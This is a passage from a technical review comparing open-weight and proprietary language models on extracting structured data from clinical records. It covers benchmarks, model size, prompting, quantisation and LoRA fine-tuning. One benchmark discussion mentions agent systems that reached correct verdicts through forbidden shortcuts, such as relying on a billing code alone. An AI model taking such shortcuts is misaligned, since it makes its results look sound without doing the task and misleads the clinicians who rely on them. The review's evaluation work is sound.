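Whether newer models help probably depends on what makes a field hard to extract. Some answers are stated in the report, such as "no liver metastases", while others have to be inferred. A prescription for baclofen, a muscle relaxant, suggests that a patient has spasticity (abnormally stiff muscles) even if the note doesn't mention it. A patient's number of pancreatitis attacks may not appear in any single note, so a model has to combine notes from several years. The NIH result on drug abuse and the decline among sicker patients in Zurich don't separate these difficulties, but other tests come closer to doing so.

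### When the text states the answer

ClinBench consists mostly of fields that documents state fairly directly. The models had to find the cancer stage and tissue type in 774 pathology reports, atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat) in 700 reports on heart tracings, and employment and housing status in 1,405 hospital notes. With the structured prompt, GPT-4o mini matched GPT-4o's F1 of 0.92, and GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, scored only 2 points lower, which leaves newer models little room to improve. The scores may not reflect failures on rare categories, though, because ClinBench weights each category's F1 by its number of true cases, so a model could miss most of the few homeless patients with little effect on its score.

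Local models can also match humans on such fields. *Data Extraction From Oncology Imaging Reports by Large Language Models* reports a preregistered test on 300 German radiology reports. All the local models were non-inferior to humans at recording which organs had metastases, but inferior at classifying how the cancer had responded to treatment, which can require a judgement about how the findings have changed.

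*Large Language Model Performance in Structured Data Extraction* (Černý, Májovský and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on the Czech records of 172 neurosurgical patients, with a median of 33 documents per patient. The study asked the models for 35 fields in JSON and measured accuracy by type of field.

| Type of field | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Yes/no | up to 95% |
| Number | about 89% |
| Short text | about 78% |
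| Multiple choice | about 75% |

Chance, rather than reading ability, explains part of the decline, because a model that guesses will be right half the time on a yes/no field but less often on one with five options. The human extractors also disagreed on 7.4% of entries before reaching consensus.

The four most accurate models were all proprietary. GPT-4.1 scored highest at 87.6%, followed by GPT-4.5, Claude 4.1 and Grok 4 at between 84% and 86%. GPT-5 was released after GPT-4.1 but was not in the top four. The abstract gives no score for an open-weight model, so the study is better evidence about which fields are hard than about the gap between open-weight and proprietary models.

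### When the text only implies it

Neurologists often describe a sign without naming it. A note may say that a patient was clumsy when touching finger to nose but never mention ataxia, the loss of coordination. *Note-Level Phenotyping of Multiple-Sclerosis Notes by a Large Language Model* (Hier, Srinivasula and Carrithers, 2026) tested whether models could recognise such descriptions in 100 notes from a Chicago hospital. GPT-5.2, a local copy of Llama 3.1 8B, a pre-medical student and a senior neurologist each marked 17 signs and symptoms as present or absent in each note. The two humans disagreed on 165 of the 1,700 labels, and the neurologist settled those cases to produce the reference standard.

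| Reader | Precision | Recall | F1 (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senior neurologist | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.83 (0.75–0.87) |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.73 | 0.92 | 0.80 (0.74–0.84) |
| Pre-medical student | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.78 (0.72–0.81) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.69 (0.62–0.73) |

These are macro-averages over the 17 categories. The neurologist's score is probably too high, because the same person decided the disputed labels.

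GPT-5.2 was clearly better than Llama 3.1 8B. It missed 22 of about 285 findings in the reference standard, while Llama missed about 43. It also added 83 findings that were not in the standard, compared with roughly 136 for Llama. Llama trailed by 10 points of F1 with the counts pooled over all categories. But Llama 3.1 8B is a small model from 2024, and Hier and colleagues ran it with weights compressed to 4 bits. In the NIH study, the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 trailed the 70-billion version by about 8 points, so size alone might explain most of the gap with GPT-5.2. A fair test of open weights would have included a model such as GPT-OSS-120B.

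Hier and colleagues then reviewed the 83 findings that GPT-5.2 had added and judged 45 of them probably right and missing from the human labels. If all 45 were right, GPT-5.2's pooled precision would rise from 0.76 to about 0.89. The team didn't review Llama's additions, some of which were presumably right too, so the corrected gap between the models is unknown.

The other 38 additions were errors. In 16 of them, GPT-5.2 marked a finding that the note had ruled out or described as resolved, such as ataxia where the note read "No ataxia". So a recent proprietary model can still get an explicit statement wrong. Another 12 errors rested on weak evidence, and in six GPT-5.2 treated a past problem as current. In the remaining four, it inferred a symptom from a drug, such as spasticity from a baclofen prescription.

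The baclofen inference is medically reasonable, but the prompt limited the model to explicit statements. The Stanford prompt for lung disease did the opposite and counted a patient taking nintedanib or pirfenidone, two drugs for lung scarring, as having the disease. An inference can therefore be correct in one project and an error in another. A stronger model may make more such inferences, but the researcher still has to specify in the instructions which ones are wanted.

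### When the answer lies across many notes

The tests of long records include much newer models. *A Living Benchmark for Information Retrieval from Electronic Health Records* (Cahoon, Stanwyck and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 508 questions about Stanford patients with a median of 400 notes each. The models answered in free text instead of filling in fields. Another model then split each answer into separate facts and checked how many of the reference answer's facts were included.

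In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro was asked about a patient's history of pancreatitis. It found the attacks of December 2020 and May 2022 but left out admissions in June and August 2022, when the patient's levels of lipase (an enzyme that usually rises in pancreatitis) were normal. Each fact in the answer was right, but a doctor reading it could have reached the wrong diagnosis.

Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest recall, at 0.78, when each model received as many recent notes as fit in its context window. Three open-weight models, Kimi K2.6 and two sizes of Qwen 3.5, reached about 0.74, level with Gemini 2.5 Pro (0.73) and GPT-5.4 (0.72). Claude was the only one of the three leading proprietary models ahead of the open-weight ones, and its interval (0.76–0.82) overlaps theirs. Its answers also included many facts that the reference answers lacked (precision was 0.43), and a longer answer has more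 chances to include the right facts.

Every model did worse on questions that required combining several sources, with recall falling by 0.12 on average. The rankings can also depend on which answers are accepted as correct. When Cahoon and colleagues accepted clinician-approved alternative answers on a sample of questions, one set-up with Kimi moved from tenth to fourth.

*CliniCARE-Bench* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 systems on a harder task. Each system had to search a patient's record with software tools and return one of four verdicts: yes, no, not enough data, or medically ambiguous. One question was whether a patient had developed kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. To answer it, a system had to find the time of the scan and the patient's normal level of creatinine (a waste product that builds up when the kidneys fail), then check every later measurement against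 a published threshold.

GPT-5.5 gave the right verdict in 76.1% of 750 cases and Claude Opus 5 in 75.6%. The best open-weight model, GLM-5.2, scored 73.6%, ahead of the proprietary GPT-5.6 Sol at 73.2%. The other five open-weight models scored between 65.3% and 70.7%. GPT-5.5's lead over GLM-5.2 grew when Chatrath and colleagues gave no credit for right verdicts reached through a forbidden shortcut, such as relying on a billing code alone. GPT-5.5 then scored 71.3% and GLM-5.2 64.8%.

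This is some of the best evidence for a proprietary lead on difficult records, but the study's design may exaggerate that lead. Three proprietary models, including GPT-5.5, produced the reference verdicts by majority vote, so GPT-5.5 was partly scored on agreement with itself. Clinicians who checked a sample disagreed with 6 of 70 verdicts, enough to cast some doubt on a lead of 19 cases in 750. GPT-5.5 also judged which systems had taken shortcuts. The proprietary models ran in their vendors' own agent software, while the open-weight models all ran in the same general-purpose program.

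### Medical orders from recorded conversations

Spoken consultations add hesitations, corrections and instructions that a doctor spreads over several turns. *Empowering Healthcare Practitioners with Language Models* (Corbeil, Ben Abacha and colleagues, 2025) tested models on extracting 255 medical orders from transcripts of 100 simulated consultations. For each order, a model had to give the type, description, reason and source lines in the transcript. The five proprietary models were all from OpenAI, and the four open-weight models each had at most 8 billion parameters.

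The table shows F1 scores in per cent for five of the models, each with one worked example in its prompt. "Orders found" measures missed and invented orders, and "description" measures the overlap with the annotators' words.

| Model | Weights | Orders found | Description | Source lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | proprietary | 69.2 | 39.3 | 26.9 |
| GPT-4o | proprietary | 67.9 | 42.8 | 0.5 |
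| o1-mini | proprietary | 66.1 | 35.8 | 37.8 |
| Med42 8B | open | 65.2 | 48.3 | 9.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | open | 56.9 | 40.8 | 8.2 |

Med42, a version of Llama 3 with extra medical training, came within 4 points of the best proprietary model at finding orders and wrote descriptions closer to the annotators'. Microsoft's MediPhi, which has only 3.8 billion parameters, found fewer orders than GPT-4o when each model had one worked example in its prompt (61.0 against 67.9). Corbeil and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, claim that MediPhi matches GPT-4o, but they compared MediPhi with two examples to GPT-4o with one.

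Nearly every model was weakest at citing the source. OpenAI's reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before answering, did much better than GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which both scored about 1%. Such low scores from otherwise capable models suggest that the errors came more from miscounting lines than from failing to find the passage. Hier and colleagues instead asked for a short quotation, which software can search for in the note.

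Some outputs also couldn't be parsed, often because the model kept adding line numbers without stopping. Parsing failed for 10–20% of the open-weight models' outputs without worked examples and 1–4% with them. GPT-4o, o1-mini and o3-mini failed at most 1% of the time. But o1-preview and GPT-4.1, which is newer than GPT-4o, often produced malformed output, so a hospital that pays for a newer model may still get these failures.

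The same team tested extraction from nurses' dictations, but only with proprietary models. On 149 transcripts from three hospitals, GPT-4.1 averaged an F1 of 92.4% with worked examples and GPT-4o 90.6%. The errors included wrong values on a medical scale, where the model again had to infer the right value from the situation the nurse described.

### The gap in medical question answering

*Toward Global Large Language Models in Medicine* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared far more models than any of these extraction studies. Its benchmark, GlobMed-Bench, tested 12 proprietary and 44 open-weight models on medical questions in 12 languages, including English, Wolof and Zulu. The best proprietary model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored 77.25%, and the best open-weight model, GPT-OSS-120B, scored 74.74%.

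The 2.5-point gap may be an underestimate even for models of that generation. Yang and colleagues ran GPT-5 with its reasoning effort set to "minimal", so it did little reasoning before answering. It scored 75.98%, behind OpenAI's smaller and older o4-mini at 77.22%. GPT-5 would probably have done better at a higher setting.

GlobMed-Bench is also a poor guide to extraction performance. Four of its six datasets consist of multiple-choice questions, which mostly test what a model learned in training. In the other two, the model judges whether one statement follows from another, which is closer to extraction but involves short passages. In extraction, the answer should come from the document, and medical knowledge can cause errors if the model fills a gap in the document with what is usually true. The benchmark is most relevant to extraction fields that require inference, such as recognising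 which disease a drug treats.

### Tests of the newest models

No published study appears to directly compare open-weight and proprietary models released in the second half of 2026 on extraction into fixed fields. *KlinikeBench* (2026) includes GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, but it tests whether a model asks a patient the right questions, takes the right clinical actions and reaches the right diagnosis. Claude Opus 5.5 met all three requirements in 28.8% of tasks and GPT-6 Astra in 24.3%, which is weak evidence of how well either model reads a finished note.

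*Diagnosing the Limits of Large Language Models for Structured Scientific Evidence Extraction* (2026) compares GPT-5.4 with open-weight models from the Gemma 4, Qwen 3.5 and MiniMax families on extracting evidence from scientific papers. GPT-5.4 led on some questions and trailed an open-weight model on others. Cahoon and colleagues found similarly mixed results with the same model on hospital records.

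## How model size, prompting, compression and language affect open-weight models

An institution that runs a model itself needs enough graphics-card memory to hold the weights, so the hardware it needs depends on the smallest model that extracts information from its documents well enough. Without compression, a model with 8 billion weights fits on one ordinary 24 GB card, while one with 70 billion needs at least two data-centre cards.

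### Fifteen models on reports in three languages

Spaanderman and colleagues compared models of very different sizes on about 4,000 reports from hospitals in the Netherlands, Britain and the Czech Republic. The reports covered six use cases: liver metastases, liver tumours, brain scans, melanomas, sarcomas and soft-tissue tumours. The soft-tissue reports came in both Dutch and English, making seven sets. They tested 15 models with six ways of prompting on each set, for a total of 630 experiments. The table shows the average for each group of three models, using each model's best prompt.

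| Group | Weights | Score (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Large | over 150 billion | 0.78 (0.74–0.83) |
| Medium | 40–150 billion | 0.77 (0.73–0.82) |
| Small | 4–40 billion | 0.77 (0.73–0.81) |
| Tiny | up to 4 billion | 0.57 (0.50–0.65) |
| Medically specialised | 27–70 billion | 0.73 (0.68–0.78) |

Model size made almost no difference above roughly 4 billion parameters. Mistral Small, with 24 billion, ranked highest overall, although its average of 0.80 was slightly below the 0.81 of Llama 4 Maverick, which has about 17 times as many parameters.

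The scoring may hide some of the advantage of larger models. For free-text fields, the team used software that rates how close two phrases are in meaning, which gives high scores to some badly wrong answers. "No evidence of tumour" and "Evidence of tumour" score 0.96, and "Bladder" and "Head-and-neck" score 0.77. A model that often gets such fields wrong therefore loses few points. This doesn't affect yes/no fields, categories or numbers, which made up most of the melanoma and brain-scan sets.

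The best set-ups also came close to human agreement on the remaining datasets. On soft-tissue tumours, they scored slightly above the agreement between annotators in both English (0.76 against 0.73) and Dutch (0.70 against 0.68). On the Czech sarcoma reports, they scored slightly below it (0.76 against 0.78). The models scored well below it on some individual fields, such as the number of strokes in the cerebellum (0.65 against 0.83) and dead tissue in sarcomas (0.62 against 0.88).

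### How a prompt graph splits a task

Spaanderman and colleagues tried prompts with no worked examples, with one and with three. In chain-of-thought prompting, the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. In self-consistency, it does so several times, and the software keeps the most common answer. The sixth method, the prompt graph, breaks the form into a series of smaller questions. For liver tumour reports, a graph could work like this:

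1. The researcher draws the graph by hand, with one question at each point and arrows showing which answers lead to which questions.
2. The software sends the model the report and the first question, such as how many types of liver lesion it describes.
3. If the answer is none, the software skips the questions about lesions and fills in default values. Otherwise, it asks where the lesions are and what kind they are.
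4. The software asks whether any lesion is a metastasis. It asks where the original tumour was only if the answer is yes.
5. Earlier questions and answers stay in the conversation, and the software collects the final answers into one JSON record.

The model doesn't have to fill in the whole form at once, and it cannot name a primary tumour for a metastasis it has just ruled out. But one wrong answer near the top can cause errors in every field below it.

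The prompt graph was the best method in 37 of the 105 combinations of model and report set, ahead of three worked examples (28). Instructions alone were best in only 6. The graph's average gain over instructions alone was 12.7%, and the gain from three examples was 5.1%, although the paper's abstract gives 13% for both. Each average appears to include only the combinations in which that method was best, so a hospital that switched to a graph without testing the alternatives should expect a smaller gain.

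Using the graph also took 37.6 seconds per report, compared with 4.5 seconds using three examples. At those speeds, 100,000 reports processed one after another would take about 44 days instead of 5.

The benefit of better prompting depended heavily on the documents. The choice of prompt explained 31% of the variation in scores on liver tumours and 35% on brain scans, but less than 2% on each of the other five sets. The number of fields doesn't explain this difference, because the melanoma form had more fields than the liver tumour form. On every set, 45% to 80% of the variation came from neither the model nor the prompt alone, probably largely because a prompt that helped one model hurt another. A hospital should therefore test models and prompts together.

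### Whether medical training helps

The three medically specialised models scored about 4 points below general models of similar size, but three models are too few to show that medical training harms extraction. The intervals also overlap, and two of the three, Med42 and OpenBioLLM, build on Llama 3, which is older than any of the general models tested. That age difference could explain the whole gap.

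A fairer test compares a medical model with the general model it came from. *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (Saukkoriipi, Hernandez and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 open-weight models on 1,664 questions about the records of 183 patients in breast cancer screening or care. At 27 billion weights, Google's MedGemma answered 92.1% correctly and the general-purpose Gemma 3 answered 92.7%. At 4 billion weights, MedGemma was slightly ahead, with 74.5% against 72.6%.

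Other medical models did worse than their originals. *"Small" Large Language Models in the Hospital* (2026) reports tests at the university hospital in Lausanne, where a medical version of Microsoft's Phi-4 scored an F1 of 0.26 on finding side effects of immunotherapy and Phi-4 itself scored 0.35. The Lausanne team suspects that the medical training weakened other abilities, such as following instructions. But Med42 clearly beat the Llama model of the same size at finding medical orders in conversations. So the label "medical" is a poor guide to how well a model extracts information. In extraction, the answer should come from the document, and a model needs less medical knowledge than it would in an exam.

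### Where smaller models start to fail

Builtjes, Bosma and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Information Extraction in Resource-Constrained Settings*, found that scores fell more gradually as models got smaller. They tested nine open-weight models, prompted with instructions only, on DRAGON, a set of 28 tasks built from 28,824 Dutch medical reports. Each model's score is its average over all the tasks, and a perfect score is 1.

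| Model | Weights (billions) | DRAGON score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 | 70 | 0.760 |
| Phi-4 | 14 | 0.751 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 14 | 0.748 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 14 | 0.744 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 12 | 0.688 |
| Gemma 2 | 9 | 0.688 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 | 0.588 |
| Llama 3.2 | 3 | 0.271 |

The ninth model, Gemma 2 with 2 billion weights, never produced valid JSON. Compared with the 14-billion model, the 70-billion model scored only a point higher and the 8-billion model about 16 points lower. Part of that drop may be due to the Llama family rather than size, since Gemma 2 with 9 billion weights did much better than the 8-billion Llama model.

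Scores also depended on the type of task. The four best models scored at least 0.87 on every task that asked for a number, such as lesion size, but no model exceeded an F1 of 0.47 on tasks that required labelling each relevant word. Builtjes and colleagues attribute the low scores partly to the required format, a long list with one entry per word, which language models handle badly.

Very small models can also extract conditions that aren't present. On the records of 10,659 Calgary patients, the Llama model with 3 billion weights had a recall of 0.97 but a precision of 0.4. For every 100 conditions truly present, it would add about 145 false ones, and staff checking its entries would have to discard more than half of them. The 70-billion model would add about 41. Martin and colleagues also tested Phi-4, which had a recall of 0.81 and a precision of 0.77. It would add only about 24 false conditions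 but miss 19 true ones, compared with 3 for the smallest model.

A very small model can be good enough if the text is short and the fields are simple. In *The Performance of Large Language Models in Extracting Intestinal Symptoms*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues used local models to look for six symptoms in 1,000 one-line complaints from patients in Wuhan. Qwen3 reached an F1 of 0.85 with 1.7 billion parameters and 0.89 with 8 billion. But Llama 3.1 8B never exceeded 0.40, and DeepSeek-R1 with 1.5 billion parameters never exceeded 0.36.

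Models of similar size differ so much in accuracy that it is hard to name a minimum size. On the Finnish records, Qwen3 with 4 billion weights answered 91.1% of questions correctly, while Gemma 3 of the same size managed 72.6% and Llama 3.1 8B 79.9%. Qwen3 with 30 billion weights (95.1%) was about as accurate as the best 70-billion model (95.3%). A recent general model of about 14 to 30 billion weights is a sensible starting point for testing, and smaller ones are worth trying only if the fields are simple.

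### Reports in languages other than English

Developers train most models largely on English text, but the Finnish results don't suggest that hospitals that work in other languages need a model adapted to their own. Poro 2, a Llama model with extra training in Finnish, did worse than the original Llama 3.1 at both sizes. Poro 2 also accepted less text at a time, which hurt it on long records, but the 70-billion-parameter version trailed even on the shortest ones (92.6% against 96.4%).

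Translating the reports into English first can do much more harm. When Builtjes and colleagues had three models translate the Dutch text before extracting from it, all three scored much lower:

| Model | Dutch text | After translation |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 14B | 0.751 | 0.533 |
| Mistral-Nemo 12B | 0.688 | 0.573 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.588 | 0.337 |

Each model did its own translating, so the results may reflect poor translation more than any harm from working in English. In *Comprehensive testing of large language models for extraction of structured data*, Grothey, Odenkirchen and colleagues (2025) translated 579 German pathology reports from prostate cancer operations in Cologne into English with DeepL, a commercial translation service. Llama 3 8B extracted 91% of the fields correctly from the English versions, compared with 83% from the originals. GPT-4 and Llama 3 70B scored 97% or 98%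 in both languages.

A good translation can help a small model, but sending reports to an outside translation service gives up the main advantage of local deployment. A larger local model can make translation unnecessary.

### The memory that a model needs

A weight stored with 16 bits takes up 2 bytes, so a model with 12 billion weights needs about 24 GB just to hold them. Quantisation reduces this by storing each weight with fewer bits:

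memory in GB = billions of weights × bits per weight / 8

| Weights | 16 bits | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 16 GB | 8 GB | 4 GB |
| 12 billion | 24 GB | 12 GB | 6 GB |
| 30 billion | 60 GB | 30 GB | 15 GB |
| 70 billion | 140 GB | 70 GB | 35 GB |

Four bits can represent only 16 values, so the software divides the weights into small groups and rounds each weight to one of its group's 16 levels. If the levels for one group run from −0.8 to 0.7 in steps of 0.1, a weight of 0.234 becomes 0.2. The software also stores the spacing of the levels for each group, which takes a little extra memory.

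A model also needs memory for the text it is processing, and quantising the weights doesn't reduce that. On the Finnish records, Llama 3.1 8B at 4 bits used between 6 and 13 GB, although its weights should take only about 4 GB. A hospital with long records can therefore run out of memory even if the weights fit easily.

### What compression does to accuracy

Grothey and colleagues compressed Llama 3 8B to 4 bits so that it would run on a laptop with 16 GB of memory. Its accuracy fell from 91% to 69% on the English reports and from 83% to 59% on the German ones. Asking the model to check its own answers raised these scores to only 73% and 60%. The team also used different software on the laptop, with a setting that forced JSON output, so compression may not have caused the whole drop.

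Later tests generally found much smaller losses. *Quantized large language models in biomedical natural language processing* (Zhan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on eight public datasets, mostly drawn from published papers and exam questions. For the four general-purpose models in the main comparison, 4-bit weights cut peak memory to about a third, and average scores fell by no more than 0.015 on any type of task. Answers took 30% to 50% longer because the software has to convert the weights back as it calculates.

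The Finnish results show how much averages can hide:

| Model | 16 bits | 8 bits | 4 bits | Peak memory at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 30B | 95.1% | 94.5% | 94.1% | 20.5 GB |
| Gemma 3 27B | 92.7% | 92.6% | 92.5% | 36.0 GB |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 95.3% | 65.1% | 92.1% | 53.6 GB |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94.9% | 61.4% | 84.6% | 53.6 GB |
| Qwen3 4B | 91.1% | 91.5% | 85.3% | 10.0 GB |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.9% | 79.3% | 72.6% | 13.0 GB |

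The two 70-billion-parameter Llama models did far worse at 8 bits than at 4, even though 8 bits preserve the weights more precisely. Zhan and colleagues also found that Llama 3.3 70B lost accuracy at 8 bits on several datasets, and Med42, which derives from Llama, sometimes produced repetitive nonsense. The cause is probably how the particular 8-bit software handles these models, not the loss of precision. A hospital should therefore test the exact compressed version it plans to use, with the same software.

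Compression may harm small models more than large ones. In the Finnish test, Qwen3 4B and Llama 3.1 8B lost 6 to 7 points at 4 bits, while Qwen3 30B and Gemma 3 27B lost at most 1. *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias* reports that on a different task, sorting emergency patients by urgency, Qwen3 8B fell from 68.9% to 43.1% at 4 bits. The Wuhan models also all ran at 4 bits, and some still did well, but their task was much easier.

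When memory is limited, a compressed larger model can work better than an uncompressed small one. Qwen3 30B at 4 bits used less memory at peak than Llama 3.1 8B at 16 bits (20.5 GB against 22.7 GB) and answered more of the Finnish questions correctly (94.1% against 79.9%). Both would fit on a single 24 GB card.

### Why small models did badly in Lausanne

The Lausanne team tested six models with 8 to 24 billion parameters on French hospital documents, prompting them with instructions only. In the simplest task, the team inserted two sentences about a purple dinosaur into discharge letters and asked the models for the dinosaur's colour. Llama 3.1 8B scored an F1 of 99.8%.

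The same models did poorly on real hospital tasks. The best F1 was 0.34 for finding names, dates and other identifying details, and 0.35 for finding 12 kinds of side effect from immunotherapy. Their summaries of discharge letters scored at most 0.17 on a measure of shared wording. These scores may understate the summaries' quality, since the paper mentions no human-written reference summaries. If the team compared each summary with the full letter, even a perfect 300-word summary of a 1,500-word letter could score only about 0.2. But clinicians also criticised the summaries that the models wrote for patients, especially their tone and, to a lesser degree, their readability.

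Size doesn't explain why these results are so much worse than the Dutch ones. Phi-4, which scored 0.34 and 0.35 here, came within a point of Llama 3.3 70B on DRAGON. The Lausanne team also used a version of Mistral Small released only two months before the one that ranked highest in the Erasmus study.

The hospital's old graphics cards are also an unlikely cause. The team did not compress the weights, and it kept those that didn't fit on the cards in the computer's main memory, which slows a model but should hardly change its answers. The hardware mattered mainly because it ruled out larger models.

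The tasks and prompts are a better explanation. To report a side effect, a model has to find a condition such as colitis and decide whether immunotherapy caused it, whereas the answers to most of the Dutch fields are stated in the report. Finding identifying details resembles the word-labelling tasks on which every DRAGON model did badly. Five of the six models scored zero on names, although three of those five scored at least 0.87 on times of day. Those three could evidently read the notes, so the cause may be the instructions or safety training that discourages models from repeating personal details. One model answered "John Doe" for every document. Worked examples might have helped, and the Lausanne team suggests trying them.

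A hospital could not rely on any of these models to remove patients' names before sending notes to a proprietary model. RoBERTa, an older and much smaller language model, scored 0.94 on the same task after the hospital fine-tuned it on 3,010 of its own documents.

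## Training an open-weight model for one extraction task

A hospital can train a modern open-weight model on its own documents, as the Lausanne hospital did with RoBERTa. Each training example pairs a report with the correct answer, which can come from human annotators or a stronger model. That choice affects the trained model's accuracy and whether any text has to leave the hospital.

### How low-rank adaptation works

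Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight in the model. The training software runs a report through the model, compares the output with the correct answer and shifts each weight slightly to make the correct answer more likely. It usually keeps three extra numbers for each weight: the latest suggested change and two running averages based on past ones. At 4 bytes each, these take up 96 GB for a model with 8 billion weights, on top of 16 GB for the weights.

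Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced a cheaper method called low-rank adaptation. Most of a language model's weights sit in matrices, which are large grids of numbers. LoRA leaves each matrix W unchanged and trains a small addition to it:

W′ = W + (α/r) × BA

For a matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it works like this:

1. The software freezes all 16,777,216 weights in W.
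2. It creates two thin matrices. B has 4,096 rows and r columns, and A has r rows and 4,096 columns. The researcher chooses r, the rank. At rank 8, B and A have 32,768 numbers each, or 65,536 together, which is 0.4% of the number in W.
3. It fills A with random numbers and B with zeros. The product BA is then zero, so the model starts out behaving exactly as it did before.
4. It trains only A and B. The researcher also sets α, which controls how strongly the addition affects the model. Dividing by r means that a change of rank requires little retuning.
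5. After training, it can add the result to W permanently, so the model runs as fast as the original. It can also keep A and B in a separate file.

The saving limits how W can change. Suppose r is 1, B is the column (1, 0, 2) and A is the row (0.1, 0.3, 0). Their product has the rows (0.1, 0.3, 0), (0, 0, 0) and (0.2, 0.6, 0), which are all multiples of A. At rank 8, every row of the matrix added to W is a weighted sum of the same eight rows. Hu and colleagues hypothesized that adapting a model to a narrow task needs only a simple change of this kind. On GPT-3, whose matrices had 12,288 rows, they found that a rank of one or two could be enough. The file for each adapted version shrank from 350 GB to 35 MB, so an institution can store one large model and a small file for each task.

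Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) reports that LoRA learns as well as full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets. Going by its parameter counts, applying rank-8 LoRA to every matrix of Llama 3.1 8B means training about 22 million parameters. The extra values needed for training then take up about 0.3 GB, compared with 96 GB for full fine-tuning. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2025) reports that the two methods produce weight matrices with very different structures, even when the resulting models score equally.

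The choice of which matrices to train and the learning rate both matter a good deal in LoRA. Hu and colleagues applied LoRA only to the attention matrices, which the model uses to relate words to one another, and many later teams did the same. Thinking Machines got clearly better results by including the other matrices, even with the same number of trained parameters. It also found that LoRA works best with a learning rate (the size of each adjustment) about ten times higher than full fine-tuning needs, so a team that uses settings from a full fine-tuning guide will probably train too slowly.

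### Four ways to train a model on head-CT reports

Doctors treat bleeding inside the skull differently depending on how old the bleed is. In *Comparison of techniques for fine-tuning open-weight models for entity extraction*, Mansuri, Mehta and colleagues (2026) trained Google's Gemma 3 12B to extract the age of the bleed from head-CT reports at Emory University in Atlanta. The model had to mark each of the labels acute, subacute, chronic, and acute-on-chronic (new bleeding on top of old) as present or absent.

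The team used two training methods on each of two sources of training data. For distillation, GPT-4o labelled 2,000 real reports. For the synthetic data, GPT-4o wrote 2,000 reports, each modelled on three real ones from a pool of 300. Instruction fine-tuning trained Gemma to write a JSON record with "yes" or "no" for each label. The other method added a classification head, a small extra layer that outputs a probability for each label. All versions used LoRA at rank 8 on top of weights compressed to 4 bits. The team estimated that training needed at most 20 GB of memory, which would fit on one 24 GB card.

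Three senior radiologists independently labelled the 100 test reports and then settled their disagreements. The team had deliberately picked many reports with bleeding, and only 19 had none.

| Model | Macro-F1 (95% interval) | Reports with all four labels right | False alarms in 19 reports without bleeding |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, untrained | 0.850 (0.778–0.911) | 86 | 0 |
| Gemma, real reports, instruction fine-tuning | 0.845 (0.777–0.908) | 85 | 0 |
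| Gemma, real reports, classification head | 0.792 (0.673–0.862) | 75 | 4 |
| Gemma, untrained | 0.667 (0.555–0.747) | 66 | 1 |
| Gemma, synthetic reports, instruction fine-tuning | 0.645 (0.523–0.729) | 58 | 2 |
| Gemma, synthetic reports, classification head | 0.635 (0.480–0.739) | 54 | 8 |

The source of the data mattered more than the training method. Using real reports instead of synthetic ones raised macro-F1 by 0.200 with instruction fine-tuning and by 0.157 with the classification head. With real reports, instruction fine-tuning scored only 0.054 higher than the classification head. Even that may overstate its advantage, because Mansuri and colleagues applied LoRA to all the matrices for instruction fine-tuning but only to the attention matrices for the classification head.

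Mansuri and colleagues state that neither kind of synthetic training beat the untrained model at any training size, but their own figures contradict this. The classification head trained on 1,000 synthetic reports scored 0.735, higher than the untrained model, although the interval (0.563–0.837) is too wide to show a real gain. The team also compared training set sizes on a separate set of 100 reports. For the best method, 1,000 real reports worked better than 2,000 on this set, and the model trained on 1,000 scored 0.812 on the test. A hospital that chose its training size this way, as is usual, would therefore have ended up further behind GPT-4o than the headline result suggests.

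### How the student copied its teacher

The trained Gemma scored 0.005 lower than GPT-4o, with an interval of −0.021 to +0.011 for the difference. The scores for each label help explain why the interval is so narrow for only 100 reports. The untrained model's score for acute-on-chronic can be calculated from its average.

| Label | Reports with the label | GPT-4o | Best trained Gemma | Untrained Gemma |
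|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acute | 40 | 0.920 | 0.920 | 0.864 |
| Subacute | 5 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.471 |
| Chronic | 6 | 0.480 | 0.462 | 0.333 |
| Acute-on-chronic | 11 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

GPT-4o and its student, Gemma, differ only on chronic bleeds, by a single report. The scores imply that both models found all six chronic bleeds, but that GPT-4o also marked 13 other reports by mistake and Gemma marked 14. Both often mistook old strokes, scarring or the effects of surgery for old blood. Because the two models made nearly the same errors, the test gives good evidence that distillation reproduced GPT-4o's behaviour. It gives much weaker evidence that either model is accurate enough to use, because about two-thirds of the patients either one listed as having a chronic bleed would not have one.

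Adding more of GPT-4o's labels would not fix this. Training can average out random labeling errors, but the trained model learns the consistent ones. The training set had 500 reports for each label, so if GPT-4o was no more precise on those reports than on the test, more than 300 of the reports it labeled "chronic" were mislabeled. Having a radiologist check the "chronic" reports would probably help more than doubling the training set.

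The macro-F1 gain over the untrained model also depends heavily on one rare label, subacute bleeds, which only five test reports had but which accounted for about three-quarters of the rise. Training clearly did help, because the number of reports with all four labels right, which is less sensitive to the rare label, rose from 66 to 85. But part of the gain may come from a difference in the forms the models filled in. The untrained Gemma answered more detailed questions about the age and density of the blood, and the team counted a label as present if any matching answer was positive, which makes false alarms more likely.

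All the reports came from one institution, and Mansuri and colleagues did not measure how often the radiologists disagreed. Every report in the training data described bleeding, because the team intended the model to run only after another step had found a bleed.

### When synthetic data worked

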